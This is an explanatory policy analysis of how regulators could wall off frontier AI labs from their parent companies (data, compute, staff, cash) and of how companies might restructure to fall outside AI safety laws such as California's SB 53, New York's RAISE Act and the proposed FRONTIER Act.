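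An inspector could check access logs to see whether anyone at the parent had copied the weights. A ban on copying would need exceptions for cases such as the small Gemini models Google puts on Android phones, because those weights have to leave the lab. An equal-treatment rule like BT's would forbid giving Search a new Gemini earlier or on better terms than other customers, and the inspector could check this by comparing release dates, prices and response times. Product teams would work more slowly, because they could no longer ask a colleague to change the model.

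The wall would also have to cover the data that coding models take in from the parent company. By October 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, according to Pichai, and the share has grown since. Search can use software written by Gemini without becoming part of the lab, but a coding model reads the parent's software as it works, and the engineers' corrections are useful training data.

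The lab and the parent's infrastructure also improve each other. In May 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system built on Gemini that searches for better programs. It found a way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Two separate companies could do such work, but they would have to agree on who could see the code and who owned the improvements. Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, so even listing the code each side needs would take a lot of work.

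### How user data gets into a model

A lab can include users' posts, videos and other records in the first stage of training. It can also train the model on how people use the finished product. If someone asks for a recipe, rejects the first answer, rewords the question and accepts the second, the lab can use the two answers as an example of what people prefer. A model can also read a user's email to answer a question without learning anything permanent from it, unless the company keeps the exchange for training.

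In their *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European regulators in the DMA High-Level Group call user interaction data "key" to keeping AI markets open to competition, and note that large platforms do not share it with others. More users produce more feedback, which helps improve the model and attract more users.

A data wall would start with separate storage, and staff on each side would have no permission to open the other side's files. Each record would carry a label with its source and what its owner had agreed to. The lab would list the data used in every training run, and an auditor could compare that list with the labels.

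Such a wall could still let the parent sell the AI unit some data at a price that outsiders would also pay. Existing deals could guide that price. In 2024, for example, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to Reddit users' posts. Personal data is harder to sell this way because the people it describes have rights over it.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

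The European Union has come closest to building a data wall by law. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large platform companies designated by the European Commission, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a core service, such as a search engine or social network, with data from its other services. It also needs consent to use personal data from a core service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse. Users who refuse must get an equivalent but less personalised service, and the company may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

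It is unsettled how the article applies to AI training. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025) treat "service development" as a purpose that needs its own consent, separate from personalised content or advertising. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks AI training arguably counts as service development. If so, Google would need specific consent from its European users to train Gemini on their searches when that involves combining or reusing data across services. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

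Under the draft, Article 5(2) would not stop a service from using data it collects directly from its own users. Google could therefore use conversations in the Gemini app to improve that app, subject to ordinary privacy law. It is unclear whether putting the improved model into Search would count as using the data in another service.

Closely connected services may share data without this consent, but only the data that the shared function strictly needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Google could pass a question from Search to Gemini for an answer, but could not rely on this exception to keep the question for the next training run. If Gemini is part of Search, however, the question has not moved between services. The High-Level Group accepts that an AI component may be either part of an existing platform service or a service of its own. Google's merging of AI and search could therefore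 legally weaken the separation of data between them.

A German court has further weakened the DMA's barrier to combining data across services. In May 2025 a consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, but the court refused. According to PPC Land's *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties*, the court held that putting partly de-identified fragments from two services into one unstructured training set is not the "combination" that the DMA forbids.

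Suppose a woman writes on Facebook that she is training for a marathon and posts a picture of her injured knee on Instagram. Meta combines her data if it links the two posts to build a profile of her but, on the court's reading, not if it adds both to a training set with billions of others. That distinction makes sense for privacy, since the model may never connect the two posts. But it does little to separate Meta's AI lab from the rest of the company, because the lab still learns from two social networks that no rival can use in the same way. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and before the draft guidelines, so a later court could decide differently.

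Enforcement of Article 5(2) has otherwise concentrated on advertising. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because users who did not want personalised advertising had to pay for a subscription. The European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) lists this as one of two decisions with fines. *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age* (Bendinelli, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, the Commission had not listed any AI assistant as a core service or designated any company that offers only AI. Many of those consulted for the law's first review wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing, but Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission chose to focus on enforcing the existing rules.

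Other European policies would let more data move. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open Android to rival AI assistants, according to Stan's *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The order addresses Google's advantage by giving rivals some of the same data, but does not restrict DeepMind's access. In October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make personal data easier to use for AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

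An earlier German case shows how long it can take to wall off data. In February 2019 the country's competition authority told Facebook to stop combining data from its different services without users' consent. The authority's president called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data. Facebook fought the order through the German and European courts, and the authority closed the case only in October 2024, after more than five years in which a frontier lab could train several generations of models.

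### Can anyone find a breach, or undo it?

Outsiders usually cannot tell what a model learned from. *The regulation that cried wolf* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) points out that one can neither assert nor rule out that a model's training set held personal data. Some statistical tests are meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training set, but Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that, for large language models, these tests barely beat guessing in most cases.

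An auditor with access to the parent's systems could plant fictitious users in Google's search records, each with an unusual phrase, and later test whether Gemini can complete the phrases. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2019 that researchers can measure memorisation this way, by putting invented strings into a model's training data. If Gemini completes the phrases, the records have reached the lab. A failure to complete them proves little, since models often don't memorise text they have seen only once and a lab could filter out odd records. The parent could also pass on much of the data's benefit without sharing any original records, by training a small model on the data and having it write examples for the lab.

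After a breach, removing the data is harder than finding it, because of the way training works. At each step *t*, the lab shows the model an example *x* and adjusts all its weights *w* slightly:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), x(t))

Here *g* is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the model's error on that example, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the fifth example should not have been there, the only certain way to remove its influence is to go back and train again without it. The lab could calculate the adjustment it caused and subtract that from the finished weights, but this would not undo its effect on later adjustments, which all started from weights that the fifth had already changed.

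Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, but these often hide knowledge without removing it. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested a model that another team had used unlearning on to remove dangerous information. Further training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous ability.

Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, as the FTC did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. But ordering Google to delete Gemini would disrupt products with more than a billion users, so a regulator would hesitate to threaten it over a few badly labelled files. Separation would also leave DeepMind with models that contain whatever they had already learned from Google's users, and DeepMind could use those models to produce training data for their successors.

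### Sharing chips by contract

Computing power is much easier to track. Chips are physical, scarce and expensive, and data centers already record which customer uses them and for how long. A wall does not require separate buildings, because two competing labs can share a site if they have a contract. SpaceX said in its prospectus, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while selling capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

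The same contract shows the weakness of renting, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. A lab that had just left its parent would want much longer notice, because otherwise the former parent could threaten to withdraw the chips in the middle of a training run.

A fair-access rule for computing power would have to cover delivery dates and priority as well as price. If two labs pay the same rate for 50,000 new chips, but one gets them in March and the other in September, the first can finish its next model half a year earlier. Inside a shared data center, scheduling software ranks jobs and interrupts some when chips run short, so a small change in priority can be worth more than a discount. The scheduling records would expose most favoritism, though a cloud division could still understate its spare capacity, as American electric utilities could with their transmission lines.

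Custom chips need a different rule because Google's chip designers plan years ahead and benefit from knowing what DeepMind's next models will need. Banning them from discussing this with DeepMind could make both the chips and the models worse. Regulators could instead require Google to give other large customers the same technical information as DeepMind at the same time, as the FCC did for telephone networks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, which gives an auditor at least one very large contract to compare with DeepMind's terms.

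Strictly separate pools of chips would leave some chips idle for part of the day. Suppose Search needs 70,000 chips for the twelve busiest hours of the day and 30,000 for the rest. With a shared pool of 100,000, the lab gets 30,000 during the busy hours and 70,000 the rest of the time, an average of 50,000. If each side had its own chips, Search would need 70,000 and the lab 50,000, for a total of 120,000, or 20% more. Search could avoid the waste by selling its spare hours to the lab, but then the pools would no longer be separate.

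### Researchers who move

The simplest staff rule would stop anyone from working for both the AI unit and the rest of the company. Kavukcuoglu, for example, could not run DeepMind and also be Google's chief AI architect. Payroll records, job titles and building passes would reveal most violations. Bonuses would also have to depend on the unit's results instead of the whole group's.

Knowledge is harder to wall off when employees change units. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Search remembers which experiments failed, and no inspector can monitor every informal conversation. Europe requires senior managers of some electricity networks to wait four years before returning to the rest of the group. Four years is a very long time in AI research, and many people would probably leave for a competitor rather than wait. California, where Google has its headquarters, also refuses to enforce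 most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival, so lawmakers would have to write any waiting period into the statute.

A company can also acquire researchers and technology without buying the business they work for. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who became one of Gemini's technical leaders. A separated DeepMind could lose its best people to Google in the same way, and a rule against hiring them would hurt the researchers as much as the companies.

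### What a frontier lab costs

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These totals include data centers for cloud customers and, at Amazon, warehouses, so they far exceed the cost of the companies' own labs.

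Even these parent companies are running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A lab separated from its parent would lose less protection than it would have a few years ago, because the parent now also has to raise money from investors.

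A newly separated lab without multi-year computing contracts would face the high short-term prices that Anthropic, which has no parent company, pays for some of its computing. Anthropic pays much more for short-term computing than for computing under its multi-year contracts. Its revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

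The commitments are much larger than the loss. Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with payments spread over roughly two decades. The total is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, but it has more than seven times Anthropic's revenue.

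Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It built up that reserve by raising $108 billion in three rounds over about nine months. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion the following February, and Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) reports another $65 billion in May 2026. Investors were willing to fund a standalone lab in 2026, but that lab's sales had grown twelvefold in a year.

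### A hypothetical subsidy

A hypothetical frontier unit spends $40 billion a year on computing and has no other costs. It sells $10 billion of model access a year outside the group. Its parent also uses the models in its own products, and an unrelated customer would pay $12 billion a year for the same use. If the parent pays that price, the unit's revenue is still $18 billion a year less than its costs.

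| Hypothetical, $ billion a year | Functional separation | Legal separation | Ownership separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sales outside the group | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment for the parent's own use | 12, as an entry in the group's books | 12, under a contract with the parent | 12, under a contract with the former parent |
| Gap | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Who covers the gap | The parent, from its general budget | The parent, by buying shares or lending; outside investors if the law caps its support | New owners and lenders, or the unit spends less |

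Under functional separation, the parent pays the full $30 billion whether or not it records $12 billion of that as an internal purchase. Under legal separation, the subsidiary has its own creditors and accounts, so the remaining $18 billion must be recorded as new shares or a loan. A law could then cap that funding, as Britain caps what a ring-fenced bank may lend to its affiliates. After a change of ownership, the former parent owes only what its contract requires.

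The parent could get around a cap by overpaying for the unit's models. If it agreed to pay $30 billion for access worth $12 billion, the $18 billion subsidy would look like part of an ordinary purchase, and the unit would report no loss and would not need to issue new shares or take out new loans.

The parent can hide more help in the price of computing. Suppose the chips that it rents to the unit for $40 billion would cost an outsider $50 billion. The hidden subsidy is then

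H = (P − V) + (M − C)

where P is what the parent pays for access, V is what an unrelated customer would pay, M is the market price of the computing and C is what the parent charges. In this example H = (30 − 12) + (50 − 40) = 28. A unit that appears to break even is receiving $28 billion a year. At market prices it would lose exactly that much, because it would pay $50 billion for computing and earn $22 billion.

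The price can also be too low. If the parent paid only $2 billion for access, the lab would seem to cost the group much more than it did, and Search would be getting $10 billion of AI that a rival search engine would have to buy. An inspector would have to check whether the price was too low as well as too high.

The result depends on V, the fair price of the parent's use, and there may be no comparable customer from which to estimate it. If that use would cost $24 billion at the published API price, a 50% volume discount gives a fair price of $12 billion, and a 20% discount gives $19.2 billion. Both discounts are plausible for a customer this large, so the inspector could not show that a payment of $19 billion contained any subsidy.

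Tax authorities also have to judge whether prices are fair when a multinational company sells to its own foreign subsidiaries. In 2023 the US Internal Revenue Service told Microsoft that it owed another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how it had divided profits among its subsidiaries. Microsoft disputes this. Such prices can still be in dispute a decade later, so a regulator is unlikely to settle the price of Gemini before the next version comes out.

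Ownership separation makes overpayment less likely, because the former parent's shareholders would be giving their money to someone else's company. But a cloud company that invests in a lab and also sells it computing power, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, can still favour the lab by charging it less, in the hope that its stake in the lab will rise in value.

### Which walls could a regulator enforce?

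| Rank | Wall | What an inspector could check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing power | Contracts, meters, delivery dates and scheduling records | Understated spare capacity; early knowledge of chip designs |
| 2 | Cash | Share purchases, loans and guarantees | Subsidies hidden in prices |
| 3 | Products | Copies of the weights; release dates and terms for each customer | Versions made to suit the parent |
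| 4 | Staff | Payroll, job titles, bonuses and waiting periods | What people remember and tell each other |
| 5 | Data | Storage permissions, consent labels and lists of training data | Copied or rewritten data; everything already in the weights |

Cash is the second easiest of the four to wall off. It would be the easiest if an inspector only had to find direct payments, but the largest subsidy could be in the price of model access, and honest experts may disagree about that price by billions of dollars. A change of ownership would move cash back to first.

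The last two are harder to rank because both involve knowledge that nobody can take back. But a researcher's knowledge of unfinished experiments goes out of date within a year or two, and the inspector knows that the researcher has moved. A data breach can happen without anyone changing jobs, and its benefits can pass from one model to the next. Selling the lab would not remove what its models had already learned.

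## How could a company reorganize to escape the rules?

Every wall described so far separates legal entities, and a company can create, merge or sell legal entities without changing anything its engineers do. Companies can use that freedom for regulatory arbitrage, which the tax scholar Victor Fleischer traced to "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment", in the words of an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010). American banks used such a gap when they moved government-bond trading into their securities affiliates to get around Glass-Steagall's limits.

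Companies reorganize to escape rules less often than they could. Law professor Elizabeth Pollman's post *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists the limits that Fleischer identified: the law itself, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. For example, a court may ignore a structure that exists only on paper, and legislators who feel cheated may pass a harsher law. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) adds that companies need public acceptance, and that a place's laws come with its resources. A lab that left California for lighter rules would also leave behind many of the engineers it wants to hire.

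Transaction costs are probably the main limit on reorganizing to escape frontier AI rules today. Current American laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, and New York's penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A group with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue would spend more on the reorganization than it saved. The Sanders bill would take half of an AI company's shares, and a company could spend billions on avoiding that and still come out ahead, so definitions matter more in stricter rules.

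### Whom do the laws cover?

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

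The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and report regularly on risks from internal use. A developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million, then raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

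New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's RAISE Act this year to use the same revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027. The bill also defines "person", which SB 53 does not, and includes any "group of persons acting in concert". Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and renew it whenever a model changes owners, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one must list only holders of at least 50%. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would no longer have to list Microsoft's stake of about 27%.

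The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

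Congress has considered two versions of a federal test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, it would have covered developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and put heavier duties on those above $500 million, with affiliates' revenue counting toward both thresholds. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the sponsors were "still evaluating the right threshold".

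The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill that grew out of the draft, has no revenue floor for its basic duties. Its two upper tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to committee on July 23.

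| Law or bill | Status | Size test for the heavier duties | Do affiliates count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than $500 million in revenue in the last calendar year | Yes, for revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same | Yes, for revenue; people acting in concert also count as one developer |
| EU AI Act | In force | None; the model must exceed 10^25 operations | No need |
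| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | More than $500 million in revenue | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large | In committee | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | In committee | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Yes |

### A hypothetical group with four structures

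Suppose a group earns $300 billion a year and moves its model training into a new, wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiary spends $10 billion a year and uses 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model. It sells only to its parent, which sets the price at $400 million a year. The parent covers the rest of the cost by buying new shares in the subsidiary.

If a law counted only the subsidiary's revenue, the lab would fall $100 million short of the $500 million threshold. It would still be subject to California's basic duties, which have no revenue test. If the law counts affiliates, as all the American texts above do, the parent's $300 billion in revenue puts the lab far over the threshold despite the low internal price.

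Next, the group divides the training between two subsidiaries. The first trains the general model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and passes it to the second, which uses another 0.9 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. Labs already train in stages like these, so the division would not be technically unusual. New York's definition covers this arrangement because two subsidiaries that follow one plan are acting in concert. California's law adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, and its definition of a developer refers to the amount that "the person has used, or intends to use". The state would have to argue that the total includes the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model, or that the parent initiated the whole project, though it would have a good case.

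No company is known to have split a training run for this purpose, and doing so gets harder as models grow. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. xAI would have needed at least five subsidiaries to keep each one within the threshold. Splitting the run would make no difference under the European law, because its threshold applies to the model's total.

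In the last version, the group spins off the lab to its shareholders, and nobody controls both companies. The lab keeps its staff, its model and its contract with its former parent.

| Hypothetical structure | Revenue that counts | Operations that count | Heavier duties under a $500 million test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subsidiary, counted alone | $0.4 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | No |
| One subsidiary, counted with affiliates | $300 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
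| Two subsidiaries, counted with affiliates | $300 billion | 0.9 × 10^26 each, or 1.8 × 10^26 together | Yes in New York, arguable in California |
| Spin-off with no common controller | $0.4 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | No |

The spin-off is a real separation of ownership, the strongest form, and it takes the lab below the revenue threshold. The former parent's revenue might still count for a while, because the test uses the preceding calendar year's figures. Once the lab had been independent for a full year, only its own $400 million would count. It would then no longer have to publish a safety framework, even if a government had ordered the split for safety reasons.

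The FRONTIER Act would limit the damage but not prevent it. Over three years the independent lab would spend $30 billion and bring in $1.2 billion in revenue. It would qualify as large, but the top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue as well as the spending, so the lab would lose its outside verifier. A lab that spent $30 billion and had no revenue would not qualify as large. Requiring either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, would fix this for labs that spend heavily, though it would also bring in companies with high revenue and small AI budgets. New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that avoided the problem by basing its threshold only on whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models.

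A spun-off DeepMind's revenue would almost certainly stay above $500 million, because its new owners would insist on a real price for Gemini. The gap matters more for a lab that does years of research before selling anything, as Safe Superintelligence planned.

The subsidiary that sells only to its parent also creates a reporting problem. The duty to report on a new model begins only when a third party can use it, so the lab could argue that selling to its parent does not count. The parent, which then offers the model to a billion users, could argue that it owes no report because it did not train the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would owe the report. The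 better reading is that a parent that orders and pays for a training run has initiated it, but neither state's definition makes this explicit.

### What counts as control?

A rule that counts affiliates depends on how control is defined, and neither state defines it. Their definition of an affiliate closely resembles one in American securities regulations, which treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or any other means. If courts adopted that meaning, a parent with 40% of the votes and the right to choose the chief executive would probably still count as controlling the company.

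The U.S. Senate text of the Sanders bill instead borrows from tax law, which generally combines companies only when ownership exceeds 50%. Two partners that each own exactly half of a lab could therefore keep its receipts separate from their own. An ownership threshold is easy to apply but also easy to stay under, while a test based on control can leave a company and its regulator arguing for years about who controls a business.

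Combining affiliates can even lower the total AI receipts counted. The Sanders bill treats affiliates as one company when it adds up those receipts, and tax rules of this kind usually ignore sales between members of a group. In the example, the lab's $400 million would not count, leaving only the group's AI receipts from outside customers. For today's large technology companies, those receipts are still well over $200 million.

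A spin-off is less useful for escaping the rules when a founder controls the company. Elon Musk, for example, would probably control both halves of a divided SpaceX, so they would remain affiliates. Alphabet is harder to judge because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control it only when they vote together, though New York could treat them as acting in concert. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so a spin-off from either would end the affiliation.

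The FRONTIER Act appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary", and it omits the word "directly", which California's definition includes. Read literally, the Act's definition would not cover a lab that its parent owned directly, with no holding company in between. The hypothetical lab could then avoid the top tier without a spin-off. Congress could easily correct this.

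Correcting a threshold after companies have learned to avoid it would be slow. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The National Law Review notes that California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

Other measures of size also have gaps. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. It adds up users across similar products and includes affiliates. This test would cover a popular free chatbot that earned nothing, but a lab that kept its most dangerous model for internal use would have no users to count.

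Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act addresses splitting more directly, forbidding a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to stay under the law's thresholds. A similar clause, if added to SB 53, could cover training runs. The regulator would still have to show why the company divided the work, and a lab with separate teams for separate training stages would have an innocent explanation.

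### A subsidiary that cannot pay

Counting the parent's revenue doesn't make the parent pay for an accident. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 imposes no liability on developers for harm their models cause. Victims would therefore have to sue under ordinary law and collect from whichever company was responsible.

Suppose a precaution costs $600 million and removes a 2% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. It prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worth buying. Managers of a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets would weigh the same $600 million against an expected loss of only $20 million.

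No frontier lab is known to have set up a poorly funded subsidiary to limit its liability, but companies in other industries have. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a New York taxi whose owner had divided his business among ten companies with two cabs each. Each company carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law then required. New York's highest court ruled that having so little insurance was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and said that the legislature could raise the minimum if it was too low.

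The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. A 1998 Supreme Court decision provides better evidence. It gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution, and Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in 2021 that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seemed to come from lower spending on pollution controls, not from higher production. These managers ran factories rather than AI labs, but they faced the same choice as the managers in the example.

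A law could require the parent to guarantee the lab's debts, but the guarantee would have to be hard to cancel, as Johnson & Johnson's talc cases show. In 2021 the company put tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which soon filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in 2023 because a contract let the subsidiary draw about $61.5 billion from its parent's group, so it was not in financial distress. The group then replaced the contract with one for less money, and the subsidiary filed again within hours. A judge dismissed the second case too, and another judge rejected a third attempt in 2025. The parent could rewrite the guarantee because it controlled both sides of the contract. A guarantee for an AI lab would therefore need a rule against changing it without a regulator's consent.

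Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would put money aside in advance. Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or other security, and reported in 2019 that the rule substantially improved their environmental record. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better records. A frontier AI rule would probably favour large companies too, since few small labs could set aside billions.

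Setting the required amount is harder. Oil companies have plugged enough abandoned wells to know what it costs, but nobody has comparable figures for a catastrophe caused by an AI model. If the law required $1 billion and the accident did $50 billion of damage, most of the victims' losses would go unpaid, much as in the taxi case. Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

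### Hiring the makers

In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and hired most of its staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's superintelligence team. Inflection remained a separate company. Google's deal with Character.AI later that year and Nvidia's reported $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 had the same form.

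Such deals can avoid merger review, which normally begins when one company buys another. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had in effect taken over a business by acquiring Inflection's team and know-how, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but Inflection's sales were below the EU's thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after a court ruled in another case that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

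A similar deal could get around an AI safety law, though this is only hypothetical so far. For example, a small independent lab could train a frontier model and license it to a company with $300 billion in revenue. The lab would be too small for the heavier duties, and the licensee would not have trained the model. The two would not be affiliates if the licence gave the company no control over the lab. A single payment of $650 million would put the lab over the $500 million revenue threshold for the following year, but two yearly payments of $325 million might not.

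The escape would last for about one generation of models, because the big company would become a large frontier developer once the engineers moved there and began training a successor. Selling a finished model would leave a longer gap in coverage. New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act transferred a developer's responsibilities to anyone who acquired all the rights to its model. The amended law requires a new ownership filing after a transfer, but its definition of a developer still covers only those who trained the model or started the training.

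### Leasing the computers

A group can also put its data centers into a company that outside investors mostly own. In October 2025 Meta did this with Hyperion, a site in Louisiana that will cost about $27 billion to develop. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture and Meta kept 20%. Meta rents the site on leases with an initial term of four years, and has promised to compensate the investors if it leaves early and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. The arrangement keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet, and nothing suggests Meta chose it to avoid AI regulation.

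Renting chips instead of owning them would not help Meta under SB 53 or the European law, because neither depends on who owns the chips. Rent for chips used in training also appears to count as AI spending under the FRONTIER Act, which includes amounts "paid or incurred" for development. The Sanders bill covers data centers that a company operates as well as those it owns.

Jayapal's framework is easier to escape, since it would forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. A model developer could sell its data centers to a financing vehicle, sign a long lease and promise to cover most of the investors' losses. It would then own no infrastructure but still control the computers and bear much of the risk. The framework's ban on cross-shareholdings might require the developer to sell its remaining 20% stake in the vehicle, but would not necessarily end the lease or the guarantee.

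Accounting regulators have faced a similar problem. The energy company Enron kept debts off its books by placing them in separate vehicles, which accounting practice then allowed if outsiders supplied at least 3% of a vehicle's capital and met certain other conditions. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the American accounting standards board adopted a test based on who would bear most of a vehicle's losses or receive most of its gains. It later added a test of who directs the vehicle's most important activities. A separation law could borrow that approach, but a detailed test gives a company's lawyers more conditions to design a deal around, and Meta did not have to consolidate the Hyperion vehicle even under the revised rules.

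### Moving abroad

Moving a lab does little to escape laws that depend on where people use its models. The European law covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. To escape either law, a company has to give up customers. Meta did so in 2024, when it withheld its new multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from the European Union. It blamed unpredictable regulation there.

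AI companies have moved for other reasons. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury had raised questions about an American investment in it. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, the Chinese government opened a review of the deal even though the company had moved.

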